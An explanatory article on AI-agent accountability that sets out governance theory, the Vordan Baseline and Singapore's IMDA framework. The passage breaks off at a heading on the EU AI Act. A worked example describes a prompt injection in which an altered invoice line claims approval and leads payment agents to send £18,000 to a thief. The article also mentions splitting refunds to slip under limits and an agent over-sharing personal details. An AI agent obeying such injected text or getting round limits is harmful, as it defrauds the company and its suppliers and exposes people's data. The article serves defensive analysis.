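# What a company must show before it can call its AI agents accountable

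## What it means for a company to be accountable for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, data and permissions that let it carry out actions itself, not only suggest them. The model, usually a large language model, takes in the task and produces the next step. Tools are the programs it can call, such as a search function, a payment system or a mail server. Memory is the data that the surrounding software stores between steps and feeds back to the model, from notes on the current task to a customer's history. Permissions determine which systems the agent can open and what it can change in them. Without permission to act, the system is an assistant, which can draft an email but leaves a person to send it.

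The same model can serve as an assistant or an agent. An employee who asks a chatbot how to word a refund still makes the refund. Once the company connects that chatbot to its payment system, it can send money without anyone in the company acting. An assistant always leaves the last step to a person, even a careless one, but an agent may take that step itself, so someone who didn't take it has to answer for it.

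An agent usually has a provider, which develops and supplies the model or the agent, and a deployer, which uses it under its own authority. If a bank licenses an agent from a software firm and lets it settle card disputes, the bank is a deployer, and the software firm and the laboratory that trained the underlying model are both providers. Some deployers call their agents "accountable by design", a phrase that now has a published definition. Testing such a claim requires a meaning of "accountable" that a company could fail to meet.

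### An actor, a forum and consequences

The word "accountability" has long been used loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He needed a narrow definition to study whether the institutions of the European Union answered to anybody. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and judge the answer. The actor may then face consequences, good or bad.

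The forum must be a specific person or body entitled to the account, such as a board, regulator, court or customer. A company that publishes an annual report on its responsible use of AI is informing the public at large. Under Bovens's definition, this is transparency, which helps a forum do its work but cannot replace one.

Theorists disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include sanctions, and some thought reporting and debate were enough. Bovens sides with those who include the possibility of sanctions, because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. The forum need not punish anyone or hold the power to do so itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. An outside auditor that cannot fine a company could therefore still be part of a real accountability arrangement, if its findings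 go to someone who can act on them.

The duty to explain can be informal or even self-imposed, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit, but the other elements of the definition still apply. Bovens doubts that panels of clients and interest groups always qualify as accountability, since they often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences.

He also separates accountability from control. An account comes after the fact, while control includes everything that steers conduct beforehand, such as orders, budgets and rules. Much of what a company might list under "accountable agents" (spending limits, blocked tools, approval steps) is control in this sense. A company needs some of these controls to give a good account of its agents, but it can have all of them without answering to anyone.

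Bovens wrote about public bodies, which answer to parliaments and audit offices. A private company often has no obvious forum for a given decision, so his definition needs some adapting. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) turns it into four questions that anyone responsible for such a system has to answer: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. In a paper published after his definition, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can hold an actor to account. Advertising tends to use the word in the first sense, but an outsider can check only whether a company has such a mechanism.

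### A retailer that can trace everything and answers to nobody

Several related terms get confused with accountability, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. A furniture retailer lets an agent settle complaints and grant or refuse refunds. In March the agent refuses 400 refunds that customers were entitled to.

The retailer has traceability, because it keeps a full record of every message and tool call and its engineers can reconstruct each case. The provider can offer explainability, or at least a serviceable version of it, by showing that a rewording of the returns policy made the model more likely to refuse. The retailer also has legal liability, in that it will probably have to pay if a customer sues. The operations manager who switched the agent on without testing the new wording bears some responsibility, in the ordinary sense that the failure was partly her fault.

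But she left in April. The board has never asked for a report on the agent. Customers who complain get a form reply and cannot reach anyone who can reverse the decision, and hardly any will go to court over an €80 lamp. The retailer could explain itself very well, but nobody is in a position to make it do so.

An executive can also be held accountable even if she gives a poor account of what happened. Suppose the retailer had kept almost no records, but its chief operating officer had to appear before the board, failed to explain the refusals, and lost her bonus.

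The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people frequently conflate liability with responsibility. Cooper and colleagues distinguish liability from accountability by saying that an accountable party steps forward to answer for what happened, while a liable party steps forward to compensate. By this distinction, a retailer that quietly settles every claim has compensated people without being accountable to them.

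### Two older arguments that computers get in the way

Doubts about whether anyone can answer for a machine are older than language models. In a 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers would bring more and more harms for which no one steps forward. She named four barriers:

- **Many hands.** Teams, suppliers, software modules and hardware all contribute to a system, and the person nearest the accident is often not the one who made the decision that caused it.
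- **Bugs.** Developers treat errors as a natural hazard of programming, and so as nobody's fault.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** Having blamed the machine, people stop looking for the human. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
- **Ownership without liability.** Software firms claim strong property rights in their products and use the licence terms to disclaim the damage.

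Cooper and colleagues, who revisited the essay, think machine learning has raised all four barriers. Companies now build on models that other companies trained, so even more people are involved in making each system. Errors have also become easier to excuse. If a tumour-detection system is 94% accurate, as promised, its makers can attribute every missed tumour to the expected 6%, even though people chose that error rate and decided it was good enough.

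They reply to the pessimist that the barriers come from how firms make and sell software, not from the nature of computers, so institutions can lower them. They propose audits at each stage of development, and strict liability, under which the party best placed to prevent a harm pays without proof of fault. Their best evidence is the research on algorithmic fairness, where computer scientists came to expect developers to correct discriminatory outputs rather than dismiss them as statistics. Nissenbaum co-wrote the paper, so this is more her own amendment than an independent rebuttal.

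Bovens's blunter answer to the problem of many hands is that the forum can treat the organisation as a single actor and leave it to sort out internally who did what. This seems the natural starting point for a company with agents. It also rules out holding the agent itself accountable, since software cannot owe anyone a justification or suffer for a bad one. But a fine on the company may never reach the person who made the decision. That is a reason to also want an owner, a named person who answers for the agent and has the power to change or stop it.

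The second argument is more fundamental, because it would apply even if everyone involved came forward. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control. This principle is easy to apply to an ordinary machine. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who runs it within that specification takes over both control and responsibility. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is to blame.

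Machines that keep learning while in use do not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic by trial and error. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The operator did not command this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the lift had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory. Nobody had enough control to be blamed fairly. Society could either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

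Today's agents do not fit his description exactly, because most run on a model whose parameters stay fixed between the provider's updates. But the argument requires only that nobody can predict what the machine will do, and a large neural network fed with new documents, messages and stored memories is unpredictable enough to meet that condition.

The main reply shifts the question from what the machine did to the earlier decisions that put it in place. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms are blameless, and that blame for the rest is indirect and falls on designers, manufacturers or regulators. In their view, we should worry about whether people build these machines to carry a morally acceptable level of risk. Wood (2024) focuses on the users of autonomous weapons, arguing that in almost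 every case some person decided to deploy the weapon and is plainly responsible for what follows.

Matthias anticipates this in a footnote, where he grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative. Responsibility then depends largely on whether there was one. The lack of a safe alternative is plausible for a rover on Mars, another of his examples, because the signal takes twenty minutes to arrive, but much less plausible for refunds, which the retailer's own staff were handling a year earlier. A company has full control over whether to give an unpredictable system access to its payments.

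Some harms will still be nobody's fault. Bovens's definition can cover these harms and Matthias's cannot, because a duty to explain does not depend on guilt. Cooper and colleagues observe that an accountable actor may not be directly responsible for the harm, but may be chosen for their position in the hierarchy or their ability to explain. According to a review in Jotwell, the philosopher John Danaher uses "accountability gap" to describe a situation in which no one can give a public account of the harm. Companies can close that gap by appointing someone to give the account and giving a forum the right to question them, whatever philosophers conclude about blame, but they may not do so. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap he described means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

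### What agents make worse

Speed is the most obvious difficulty. Matthias noted that people cannot supervise a machine that works too fast or uses too many variables for them to follow. An agent that settles forty complaints a minute has finished before a supervisor has read the first one, so the company is accountable more for the limits it set in advance than for individual decisions.

Agents also pass work to other agents, sometimes another company's, and instructions can lose conditions on the way. "Refund this order if the photograph shows damage" may reach the last agent as "refund this order". Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, which used to build up over years of development, can now arise within a single task.

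The same request can also produce different actions on different days, because the software usually picks the model's output partly at random and because small changes in the surrounding text shift the result. One successful test therefore shows that the agent can behave properly, but not how often it will. Cooper and colleagues warn that randomness is a convenient scapegoat, because blaming it draws attention away from the people who decided to rely on it.

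Companies often let an agent use an employee's login or access token because that is the quickest way to get it running. The agent can then open everything the employee can, whether or not the task requires it. The payment system also records the agent's actions under the employee's name, so anyone who later tries to work out who did what, and on whose authority, starts from a false record.

### What it takes to establish the claim

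A company that says it is accountable for an AI agent still has to show it, and safety engineers have a format for doing so, called an assurance case. It starts with a claim precise enough that it could be false, then gives evidence and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim. A good case also lists its defeaters, the facts that would invalidate the argument even if all the evidence were sound. For example, an engineer who claims that a bridge can carry forty-tonne lorries might offer a load test as evidence and argue that the test load exceeded forty tonnes by a safe margin. Corrosion since the test would be a defeater.

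Bovens's definition yields claims that a company can support with evidence, such as "The board can question the agent's owner." Minutes of a meeting where the board did so and got answers would be evidence for this claim. An organisation chart would be much weaker evidence, because it shows who reports to whom but not whether the board has questioned the owner.

The same weakness affects policy documents, which companies tend to produce first. Say the furniture retailer's policy requires a supervisor to approve any refund above €200, and the retailer claims that no such refund goes out without approval. The signed policy is good evidence that management wanted this, but it is no evidence that the payment system enforces it, which the retailer must also show to support its claim.

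The defeaters are easy to think of. The payment system may not check for approval at all. The agent may be working through a supervisor's login, so the system treats every refund as already approved. The agent may also refund a €570 table in three instalments of €190, each under the limit.

To rule these out, somebody has to ask the live agent for a €570 refund, repeatedly and in different words, and see whether the payment goes through. Somebody also has to add up the actual refunds for each order over a few months and compare them with the approvals on file. Some of the results stay reliable longer than others. If the provider replaces the model in May, an April test is still decent evidence about the payment system's check, which nobody has changed, but poor evidence about the instalments, which depend on the model.

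## The eight conditions of the Agentic Accountability Baseline

A company can base the claims for such a case on Vordan's *Agentic Accountability Baseline* (2026), which presents eight conditions as the minimum for calling an agent deployment "accountable by design". For each condition, it lists the evidence a company must hold. The current version (0.2, June 2026) covers agents that act in live systems but not assistants, which Vordan calls copilots.

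Vordan, which published the Baseline, is a newsletter and website for security and compliance staff, though the title sounds like the work of a standards body. Dominick Costa, a New York practitioner in governance, risk and compliance, launched it in April 2026. Vordan also offers companies readiness assessments before an audit and gap reviews after one, and the Baseline ends with an address for assessment enquiries. The Baseline lists no price, but the work is presumably paid, which would give Vordan an interest in a standard that companies find hard to meet alone. Vordan counts the lack of an assessment record as a finding in itself, on the grounds that the standard is publicly available.

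The Agentic Accountability Baseline pays more attention to other people's conflicts of interest than to its own. It argues that firms selling agent infrastructure cannot credibly write an accountability standard, and it refuses their comments on the conditions that govern their own products. This prevents lobbying but also excludes the people who know best whether some of the conditions are technically possible.

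Vordan describes the Baseline as a complement to frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 and those of the American standards agency NIST. It is still a draft, and version 1.0 will follow once field assessments have validated the method. The two assessments published in Vordan's *Accountability Instruments* used a different instrument and drew only on public records, so they are not evidence that a company can meet the eight conditions. Vordan also promises sixty days of public comment before any material change to the conditions, yet it added the eighth as a minor update about a month after the first version appeared.

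McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* uses almost the same phrase differently, to describe how a company divides responsibility for agents among its staff. If a marketing team uses agents to draft its campaign emails, the marketing manager answers for the emails, and the specialist who tunes the agents answers for their accuracy and safeguards. McKinsey wants both roles made explicit and shown on the organisation chart, and expects them to merge where agents lead the work. A company could do all this without keeping logs, and could meet Vordan's conditions without any one person answering for the agent as a whole, so a customer who finds the phrase in a brochure should ask which meaning the company intends.

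### An invoice for £18,000

Suppose a building contractor uses two agents to pay its suppliers. An accounts-payable agent reads invoices from a mailbox and compares them with purchase orders, and a payment agent sends the money. The contractor requires its finance manager to approve any payment above £10,000.

On 3 June an invoice for £18,000 arrives from a scaffolding firm. It matches a purchase order, but someone has broken into the firm's email and altered the invoice. A line at the bottom gives new bank details and says the finance manager has already approved the payment. The accounts-payable agent saves the new details and passes the invoice on as "checked and approved", and the payment agent sends the money to the thief. In mid-July the scaffolding firm rings to ask why it hasn't been paid.

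The contractor's setup was fairly ordinary. The finance director signed a business case for "invoice automation" in January. The IT department gave both agents one shared login, with access to every supplier's details and to the payment system. It wrote the approval rule into the agents' instructions, but nobody turned on the payment system's own approval step. Both agents use a hosted model, which runs on the model provider's servers. The firm that supplies the agents keeps the logs.

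The Baseline sorts the evidence for each condition into three tiers:

- **It exists.** For the £18,000, the contractor would need a document that classes payments above £10,000 as sensitive, and an approval that gives the approver's role and the time.
- **The company can demonstrate it on demand.** If someone points at the payment in the ledger, the contractor must be able to find the approval that preceded it and explain any long delay between the two.
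- **It is independently verifiable.** The classification must carry a version number and a date earlier than the agents' launch.

"Independently" is a strong word here, because Vordan mostly asks for records that the company stores itself and that nobody can alter unnoticed. The scaffolder would still have to take the contractor's word that a record was accurate when it was entered. Mih et al. (2026), in *Agent Accountability Composition*, observe that most agent records are self-attested by an interested party. They want records registered with an outside service, so that someone who trusts neither the agent nor its operator can check them, but they accept self-attestation as a valid starting point. Their text is an Internet-Draft, which is a working document and not an agreed standard.

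Vordan writes that any implementation producing the required evidence satisfies the standard, but several of the evidence lists require less than the conditions they belong to.

### Who allowed the payment

Authorization provenance requires every action an agent takes to trace back to a prior human decision. The authorization record must state the role of the person who decided, the time, the permitted actions and data sources, and when the permission expires. The contractor has only the January business case, which approves a project but sets no limits or end date. Vordan firmly rejects the idea that deploying an agent authorizes whatever it then does. It also rejects standing permissions, because the decision must concern "a defined task".

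Taken literally, this demand could require a person to approve each of several hundred invoices a week, which would leave the contractor little reason to use an agent. The evidence list requires only one record per deployment. A sensible record would fall between the two, for example: "Pay invoices that match a purchase order, to bank accounts already on file, up to £10,000 each, until 31 December." The finance director could sign that in five minutes, but she would first have to think about payments to new bank accounts. The best reason for the demand is that it makes someone consider such limits, because when a permission has no stated limits, everyone involved can assume that somebody else considered them.

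Larger payments come under decision auditability. The company must decide before launch which actions are sensitive, and it must keep a record showing that a person approved each sensitive action in advance. Approval by a rule without human review does not count. The contractor can prove that the money left, but its only evidence that anyone agreed to the payment is a sentence the thief wrote. Vordan is right to require human review, because a rule checks only for problems its author anticipated. A finance manager who knows the scaffolder might wonder why it had changed banks.

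However, Vordan also accepts approval of a "class of action". The finance manager could give a single approval in January for all payments above £10,000 that match a purchase order, and every later payment of that kind would then have an approval with a role and a date. Such an approval is hard to tell apart from the automated rule that the condition excludes. A company that relies on these approvals ought to show how narrow the classes are.

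Scope integrity requires permissions to be narrow, temporary and revocable. The company needs a list showing which systems, data and tools each agent can use and when each permission expires, and a log of every grant, expiry and withdrawal. The shared login's permissions are too broad and never expire. They let the accounts-payable agent change suppliers' bank details and send money, although its job is to read and compare.

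Vordan treats excess access as a failure even if the agent never uses it. Even perfect behaviour so far is weak evidence about a system whose next action nobody can predict, and the thief needed the access only once. Permissions for a single task are less of a burden than they sound, because software can issue them. The payment agent could get a credential that works for one invoice and one bank account and expires after the transfer.

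### What the agents read, remembered and passed on

The theft worked because an agent treated a line in an invoice as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Vordan calls it "an accountability failure before it is a security failure", because the agent acts on instructions that nobody in the company gave.

Prompt integrity requires the company to log, during the session, everything that enters an agent's context, which is the text the model works from. The log should show each item's source, whether it came through a channel meant for instructions or for data, and whether a filter flagged it. The contractor still has the invoice in a mailbox, but it cannot show what else the agent had read by then or that anything had screened the invoice.

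The condition also asks the company to protect the context against manipulation. No company can guarantee this, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and filters miss some attempts. The contractor can use a filter, keep the log, and put the decisive check in the payment system, where the wording of an invoice has no effect.

The accounts-payable agent also saved the false bank details, so payment for the scaffolder's next genuine invoice would have gone to the thief as well. Memory governance requires a log of every read and write, with the task, the permission behind it and the owner of the data. Anything the agent keeps between sessions needs an owner, a purpose and an expiry or review date. Vordan goes further on writes, requiring that what an agent stores trace to "a human-authorized decision, not an autonomous inference".

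Hardly any useful agent could comply with that. An agent that notes "this supplier bills in two parts" has inferred it, and one that summarises a long task to continue it the next day has to infer what matters. If a person's permission to take notes counts as the decision behind every note, the condition rules out nothing, not even the false bank details. The evidence list is again more lenient, requiring only that a write trace to the "decision or output" that produced it, which ordinary software can log.

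The strict version is right for bank details, credit limits and approval statuses, because they determine where later payments go. A person should confirm them before the agent stores them. For other memories, it seems enough for the agent to label each note's source and for someone to delete the notes on a schedule.

Hosted models make both conditions harder to meet. When a task becomes too long for the model's context, the provider's server can compress the earlier part. OpenAI returns the compressed part as an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The contractor can keep a copy of everything it sent, but it cannot read the compressed version, so it cannot produce the full context behind a later action. It could avoid this by having the agent summarize the earlier part in plain text instead.

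Handoff traceability applies when the accounts-payable agent passes the invoice to the payment agent. The record of the handoff must identify both agents, the task, the time and the permission attached to the task, and it must be one that neither agent can alter later. The payment agent must be able to tell from this record alone who originally allowed the work, what limits apply, and whether its own next step stays within them.

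The contractor's payment agent received an amount, an account number and the words "checked and approved". Its instructions included the £10,000 rule, and it treated the word "approved" as satisfying that rule. A proper handoff record would have had to point to the finance manager's approval, which did not exist. Vordan fails a chain of handoffs for a single missing link. That is fair, because the contractor's one bad handoff hid the fact that nobody had authorized the payment.

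### Reconstructing the payment without the vendor

In July the contractor has to work out what happened. The forensic reconstructibility condition requires it to establish, from its own records, who did what, under whose authority, using what data, and why. It must do this without the vendor's servers, staff, logs or analysis tools. The records must be tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected, and any gap in the timeline counts against the contractor.

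The contractor would have to ask the firm that supplied the agents, which may be slow to reply or reluctant to find that its own product was fooled. The request may also come too late, because the scaffolder rang after six weeks and Anthropic has a 30-day data retention period for two of its models, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. If the agents ran on one of those models, the contractor could not count on the provider still having the exchange.

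A vendor can also obstruct an investigation unintentionally. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and first tried to analyse it with commercial AI models. The providers blocked the requests because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then used an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on the company's own machines. Hugging Face could finish the investigation because it had both the log and a tool for reading it. It was the victim and had not deployed the agents, but a deployer investigating its own agents would need both too.

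A company that uses a hosted model may be unable to meet this condition if "why" includes the model's full reasoning. The contractor can record every document it sent to the model, every tool call that came back, every approval and every payment, but it cannot record reasoning that the provider withholds. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that customers never receive the raw reasoning of Claude models. They get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning that Anthropic's server decrypts when the conversation continues. OpenAI's models also generate reasoning tokens before they answer, and these "are not visible via the API", according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*.

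An agent that reasons on one of these models therefore probably fails the condition as worded. But the evidence list covers only the sequence of actions, the permissions in force, the data, and the points where a person had to approve something. It leaves out "why", so the contractor could supply everything on the list while using a hosted model.

The looser version is better. To give the scaffolder a proper answer, the contractor has to show that the false line entered the agent's context, that nobody approved the payment, and that the payment system did not check. The model's reasoning might add detail, but the contractor could not be sure it accurately described the cause. The contractor should say so, and should not promise a regulator an explanation of the model's choices that it cannot give.

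A company can also run an open-weight model itself and keep whatever reasoning the model produces, but it then has to be sure of what it downloaded.

### Checking which model did the work

Model substrate integrity, the condition added in June, requires proof that the model doing the work is the one the company approved. The company must record the model and version, where and when it obtained the weights (the parameters that determine how the model behaves), and how it checked them. Vordan does not accept the name on a download page as proof, because someone could have swapped or altered the files after publication. This risk is plausible because intruders stole credentials inside Hugging Face, which distributes public models, although the company found no evidence that they had tampered with those models.

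The contractor sends text to a provider and gets text back with a model's name attached, without ever downloading the weights. That name proves no more than the name on a download page. The model can also change in the middle of a task. Several Claude models decline some requests, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how the customer can send the same request to another Claude model. Customers can also have Anthropic's server do this. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, records which model produced each response, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. The contractor should keep a similar record, though it would still rely on the provider to name the model correctly.

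In June 2026 customers got a reason to want more than that. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed, deep in a 319-page document, that the new model would give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and after protests it apologised and made the restriction visible. Work on a contractor's invoices would have been very unlikely to trigger the restriction, but some customers could have received a deliberately weakened service under the same name. A check on the weights might not have caught this, since a provider can also change a model's answers through the software around it.

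Technical checks on hosted models are at least possible. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of the hardware. The machine gave cryptographic proof of the code it was running, a process called hardware attestation, so the parties could approve that code before the encrypted questions and the weights entered the enclave. But a pilot evaluation is far from a contractor providing such proof with every invoice.

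Vordan gives two answers for a company that has no way to verify its model. Under the condition on model identity, the absence of verification "is itself a condition finding", and such a company cannot satisfy authorization provenance for any action its agents take. In the evidence list, stating that no mechanism exists "is not a gap finding", as long as the company documents the absence and assesses the risk. Vordan may mean different things by "condition finding" and "gap finding", but it defines only the second. Under this text, the contractor could document the absence, assess the risk, and pass the condition on model identity, yet still fail the one on authorization for every payment its agents made.

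The lenient answer is the one a company can work with today. It also turns an unnoticed assumption into a written risk that a board can ask about.

### How Vordan grades a failure

Vordan classifies failures by what it would take to fix them. A structural gap needs a change of architecture, for instance because the agents' supplier keeps all the logs and its product cannot export them. A procedural gap means that the system could do the job but nobody has arranged for it to, like the approval step that the contractor never turned on. A technical gap is a defect in an otherwise sound arrangement. Say the approval step is on, but a bug lets through any invoice in euros. The severity then depends on the type of gap and the condition it affects:

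| Type of gap | Authorization provenance, handoff traceability, forensic reconstructibility | Model substrate integrity | The other four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Critical | Critical | High |
| Procedural | High | Medium | Medium |
| Technical | Medium | Low | Low |

This is a reasonable order for repair work, since there is little point in writing procedures for logs that the company does not have. But the grades do not reflect the harm a gap can cause. The approval step that nobody turned on, which might have saved the contractor £18,000, is a Medium gap in decision auditability. If the step had been on and a bug had let every large payment through, the gap would be Low. A board that sees "Low" in a report will probably not realise that it can describe a failure this serious.

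The grades for model identity also contradict the rest of the document. Vordan's glossary rates it Critical when a way to verify the model exists but the company has not used it. By Vordan's definitions, that looks like a procedural gap, which rates Medium. If no way to verify it exists, the gap looks structural and therefore Critical, but the evidence list excuses it once the company has documented it.

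### What the eight conditions leave out

Suppose the contractor rebuilds its system and passes all eight conditions, but the finance manager approves another false invoice in a hurry. She realises ten minutes later, while the payment agent is working through a batch of forty. The Baseline gives her one way to stop it, because it requires that someone with the right authority be able to revoke the agent's permissions immediately. This is useful, since an agent without access to the payment system cannot pay anybody. But no condition requires anyone to watch the agents, test whether revocation works, plan for a half-finished batch, or have a way to reverse what an agent has already done, such as a procedure for recalling a transfer.

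The baseline also would not require the contractor to tell the scaffolder about the theft or make good the loss. In its wider framework for whole organisations, Vordan (2026) does ask for an incident response plan with "defined notification obligations and timelines", and for a named person or role accountable for each system. Another description of that framework from Vordan adds that an organisation must be able to correct a breakdown visibly, but neither description requires compensation.

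Vordan writes that no gap between its instruments is accidental, so it may have left these duties to the wider framework on purpose. But it applies the phrase "accountable by design" to the Baseline's eight conditions alone, and a company can meet those without adopting anything else. This is hard to reconcile with Vordan's own doctrine that finding a gap without a defined way to respond to it is "observation, not governance".

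Bovens's definition also requires a forum and the possibility of consequences. Vordan says the company may need to answer to regulators, boards and affected parties, but no condition gives any of them the right to question the company. The Baseline requires an owner for each stored memory but not for the agent itself. If the assessment finds gaps, the company records what it has promised to fix, but the Baseline sets no consequence for the finance director if she breaks the promise.

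Keeping the records that the Baseline demands is not enough to make a company accountable. The furniture retailer that refused 400 valid refunds could keep every record on Vordan's list and go on sending its customers form replies. In Vordan's defence, a voluntary standard cannot create a regulator or cut a director's bonus, and the records are worth keeping because anyone who can do those things will need them.

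## What Singapore's framework and the EU AI Act ask of deployers

Governments, unlike Vordan, can give someone the right to question a deployer. Singapore's guidance on AI agents is voluntary, so it does not create that right. The European Union's AI Act is binding law with authorities to enforce it, but legislators wrote it for AI systems in general. Its main duties for deployers cover only some agents and do not apply until December 2027.

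The Singapore guidance is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is the government agency for telecoms and media. It first released the framework in January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and published version 1.5 in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework is for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds them or buys them, and has four parts:

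- **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** Before launch, the company judges how much harm the agent could do and how likely that is. An agent that can only read a database cannot damage it, and a wrongly booked meeting is easier to undo than an email to a customer. Errors become more likely when the agent plans its own steps or reads material from outside the company. The company then limits the agent to the tools and data it needs.
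- **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** The company divides up the duties and decides where a person must approve what the agent does.
- **Implement technical controls and processes.** The company tests the agent, releases it gradually, and monitors it afterwards.
- **Enable end-user responsibility.** Users learn what the agent may do and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Staff who work with agents keep enough practice to do the job without them.

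IMDA's most useful advice is to prefer controls that the surrounding software enforces over instructions in a prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget". The building contractor that lost £18,000 had relied on an instruction in the prompt.

### Who does what

IMDA divides the work within the deployer among four groups. Senior decision makers choose the permitted uses and limit the agent's access to data. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent. Cybersecurity teams set the basic safeguards and try to break them. Users follow the rules and report problems.

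This illustration, which companies can adapt, names no single owner for the agent. The accounting firm PwC, which contributed a case study, has a "use case owner" who remains accountable for how staff use its report-writing agents. IMDA advises giving every agent a unique identity, but lets the company tie that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. If the company chooses a supervising agent, a board that wants to question somebody still has to find out who is responsible for the supervising agent.

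Under IMDA's framework, the deployer remains accountable for what its agents do, however many suppliers are involved. The framework distinguishes the model developer from the firms that supply the platform, the finished application and the tools, and advises deployers to set out each party's obligations in contracts. Contracts cannot settle everything. The EU's Product Liability Directive, for example, has its own rules on who compensates an injured person.

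A deployer should also ask suppliers for features such as logs of tool calls and a separate identity for each agent. If a supplier does not offer them, IMDA suggests finding another supplier or giving the agent less to do. The contractor could have acted on this advice in January, when it could still choose a different supplier.

Customers should know when they are dealing with an agent, what it can decide, and which person to contact if they are unhappy with a decision. The furniture retailer's customers had no person to contact. IMDA wants users to have "sufficient information to hold the organisation accountable", but the framework gives them no right to an answer, so the retailer could publish a contact address and ignore the emails.

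### Where the agent has to wait

IMDA suggests requiring a person's approval in four situations:

- The stakes are high, as with final decisions in healthcare or law, or changes to sensitive data.
- The action is irreversible. IMDA's examples are deleting data permanently, sending messages and making payments.
- The agent does something unusual, such as opening a database outside its normal work.
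- The user has asked for a checkpoint, for instance on any purchase above a certain amount.

Read strictly, this would send all the contractor's payments to the finance manager. But IMDA's framework also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, so the company can choose the threshold. The "unusual" category may be more useful here. Suppliers change the bank details on their invoices rarely enough that a person can check each change, even on a £300 invoice.

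IMDA wants requests for approval to be short and to state the risk. For high-risk actions, the company can make the reviewer write down a reason. If the reviewer can't be reached, the agent should not go ahead.

The framework also warns that human approval can be weakened by automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has been reliable so far. A finance manager who has approved 300 correct invoices will probably look less closely at the next one. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how long they take. A low rejection rate may mean reviewers are rubber-stamping, and quick answers may mean they are tired. Companies should also teach reviewers how agents typically fail and check that the reviewers know the subject well enough to judge.

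These figures are hard to interpret on their own. If one invoice in 500 is false, a careful reviewer rejects only one more per 500 than a reviewer who approves everything, and a month of figures would not be enough to tell them apart. The contractor would learn more by slipping a few false invoices into the queue and counting how many the finance manager stops.

### Two companies on their own agents

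Version 1.5 added case studies from more than a dozen organisations. The companies described their own systems, and in the two cases below they also sell that kind of technology.

Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, replaced its IT helpdesk software with an agent built on its own platform. It first scored every type of request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

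| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolves them without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample later |
| 30% | Corrections to the chart of accounts, failed connections | Proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

This is a sensible way to choose checkpoints, and a board could question the scores. Putting access requests in the lowest tier is doubtful, though. Dayos treats everything in that tier as fully reversible, but while an engineer can withdraw someone's access the next day, nobody can take back what that person has already read or copied. Before the agent closes a request, it asks for confirmation from the employee who made it, who presumably wants the access. Dayos may well limit what the agent can grant, but it does not say so. It reports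 saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but does not say how many requests the agent got wrong.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets out the employee records the agent may use, the government contribution rates, the expense claim limits, and the maximum total of the bank transfer. Salaries and account numbers stay inside a secure enclave, and the agent receives only reference codes. Every action passes through the enclave, which blocks anything the credential does not allow. A ledger records all actions, including the blocked ones.

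The credential is a good example of an authorization record. It comes from someone with a known role, it covers one payroll run, and the hardware enforces it. But the transfer limit applies to the total, so a thief could replace one employee's account number without exceeding it. Terminal 3 says the process cross-references account details before it pays. That check would have to catch the thief, but the company does not explain how it works. The ledger also appears to be Terminal 3's own, so an outsider would want to know who else can verify it.

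Google and several Singapore agencies were more candid about a trial of agents that operate a computer. They reported a specific failure, which can be more informative than a long description of safeguards. In one test, the testers gave an agent more personal details than it needed to fill in applications for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included the extra details. The testers read its recorded reasoning and found that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it knew.

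### Which agents the EU counts as high-risk

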